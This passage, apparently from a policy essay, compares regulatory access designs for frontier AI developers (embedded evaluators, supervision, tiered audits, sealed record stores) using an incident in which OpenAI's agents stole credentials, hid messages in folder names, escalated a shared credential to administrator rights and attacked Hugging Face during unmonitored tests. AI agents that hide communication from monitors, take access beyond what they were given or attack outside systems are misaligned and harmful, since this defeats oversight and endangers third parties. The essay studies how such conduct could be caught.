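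This search would have come too late to prevent the attack. It could still have led OpenAI to contain its agents sooner.

With a full copy, officials could have done the same search without OpenAI's help. They could also have run their own monitor on the tests that OpenAI's monitors skipped, and it might have flagged the new message board on 8 July. To do so, it would have had to recognise that the agents were hiding messages in folder names, which was an unfamiliar trick. The government's copy would probably also have contained the 14 stolen credentials, which anyone who broke into it could have used until Hugging Face revoked them.

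An embedded evaluator with access to the security team's messages could have learned of the problem around 26 May, on 27 June or on 5 July. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that someone or something had taken over a server its agents relied on. If the law had required the evaluator to report this within 72 hours, the government would have heard by 8 July, three days before the attack and in time to ask OpenAI to suspend its tests again. But the evaluator would have needed to follow security incidents and take this one more seriously than the on-call staff had taken the alert in June.

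Some of these designs would have worked better together. Officials could have used the 27 June alert to decide where to look, and a sealed store would have let them read what the agents had been doing. All five designs also look better in hindsight, because an official in June would not have known which alert would matter.

### Evaluators, supervisors and auditors

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, favour embedded evaluators who stay at the developer continuously. At a minimum, these evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, how it restricts what they can do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

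An evaluator with a serious concern would first take it to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or another oversight body. She would go to a government body only in particularly serious cases that the company had failed to resolve. This gives the developer a chance to correct mistakes, but in July only six days passed between the discovery of the break-in at Artifactory and the attack. A legal duty to alert the government should therefore let evaluators skip the earlier steps in an emergency. Charnock and colleagues accept that reporting to government may be hard to arrange while developers take part voluntarily.

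Wills prefers the kind of supervision that banks receive. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports and ask for more when something worried them. They could respond with anything from informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence. In June, a supervisor could have phoned OpenAI about the alert without proving that the company had broken a rule.

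Giving officials this discretion is risky, and Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for doing so: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks, and supervision could achieve the aim. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three. The first is the easiest to dispute, because a country that has never tried audited reports or a sealed store can't be sure they would fail.

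Monitoring from outside the company does not seem to be an adequate substitute for access to its records. *Signals in the Noise* rates the chance of spotting an AI system's unexpected connections to outside computers as low with public sources but high with regulatory access. It adds that many of the most revealing traces are in company records that outsiders cannot see.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying mainly on private auditors and matching their access to how much certainty the public needs. It defines four levels of assurance.

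| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current outside assessments, which rely heavily on what the company provides | Recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
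| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels show a regulator how far it can rely on an auditor's approval. An auditor working at level 1 cannot promise that the developer has hidden nothing. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when something they depend on changes. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report.

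The three proposals are less independent than they look. GovAI published Wills's post, and four people co-wrote both the embedded-assessment paper and the auditing paper. The auditing paper's other authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that could expect to do some of the work. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but they make the proposals' agreement that outsiders need deep access weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected authors would be.

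### Political misuse

A government could use safety access against its opponents. Officials might search a developer's records for embarrassing staff messages, or delay a model because the company's owner supports the other party. Wills concedes that supervisors' wide discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions.

American tax law has a partial safeguard against political misuse of government access. In 1972, President Nixon's staff gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service a list of political opponents to investigate, and he refused. Since 1998, it has been a crime for the president, the vice-president or their staff to ask the agency to audit a particular taxpayer. A law on AI records could likewise ban them from requesting a search of a particular developer's records, limit searches to defined safety risks, and let developers challenge searches in court.

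These rules work only if someone can detect a breach and is willing to prosecute. Breaches are easiest to detect with a sealed store at the developer's site, where both the company and an outside body can see each search, and hardest with a full government copy, which officials can search without the developer knowing. No design would protect a company from a government that ignored the courts, but such a government could seize the records anyway.

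### A target for thieves

Wills also warns that access to companies' information could make supervisors a target for hackers. The risk is greatest if the government holds a full copy of the transcripts, because that would put several developers' methods and unpatched security flaws in one place. A government can avoid most of this risk by leaving the transcripts with the developers.

Anyone who stole a regulator's passwords could gain access to every developer's archive. Shared access has already caused problems at OpenAI, where many research systems used the same Artifactory credential and the company's agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator rights. Officials should therefore have a separate login for each developer, valid for only one session, or read the archive on site. Developers must also keep the archive out of their agents' reach, because the agents could attack it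 themselves.

### Companies that write less down

A developer that knows officials may read its transcripts has a reason to keep fewer of them. It could delete the chains of thought, shorten the logs or move sensitive work to a system outside the archive. A law can require developers to record, for example, every tool call and all the reasoning a model writes, and can penalise gaps in the records. Developers also have their own reason to keep detailed logs, because they need them to find faults in their agents.

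The law would have less influence over what employees say. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. An engineer who would have written down a worry about an agent might mention it over lunch instead. Legislators could reduce this effect by excluding employees' messages from the archive, but officials would then lose some of the context for an agent's actions.

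A recording duty also cannot preserve reasoning that a model never writes down. OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, according to tests cited by Charnock and colleagues. If this trend continues, transcripts will reveal less about why an agent acted, even if the developer keeps all of them.

### Inspectors who grow too close

An evaluator who works in a company's office for years may start to see its problems as its managers do, and may hope for a job there, since developers can pay far more than a government. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assessments and having off-site colleagues review their findings. Each rotation loses some knowledge of the company's systems, so review may be the more practical safeguard while experts are scarce.

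Private evaluators also risk the developer refusing to work with them again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power". OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. At least 20 business days are often necessary, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted.

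Money and personal ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing encourages it to stay on good terms with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation but says that governments or a shared pool should eventually fund evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

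A government inspector with a legal right of entry does not depend on the developer for permission or money. She can still grow too friendly with the staff, so rotation and outside review remain necessary.

### Officials who cannot use the data

Access is of little use to people who don't understand what they see. Governments rarely match developers' salaries, although Wills thinks some experts would accept less for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do the technical work, so that oversight doesn't rely entirely on governments for expertise. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", working to standards the government had approved, could withdraw their accreditation. The public would then depend on the nonprofit to notice lenient auditors, which also requires some expertise.

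Even specialists struggle with some of the questions, so hiring better officials won't resolve them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University and co-wrote both papers, told NPR that assessments become less accurate as they move from one model to many agents working together.

Other checks need much less expertise. An official can confirm that an archive has no unexplained gaps, that someone answered each serious alert, and that a monitor covered every test. The last check would have revealed OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests before any agent reached Hugging Face.
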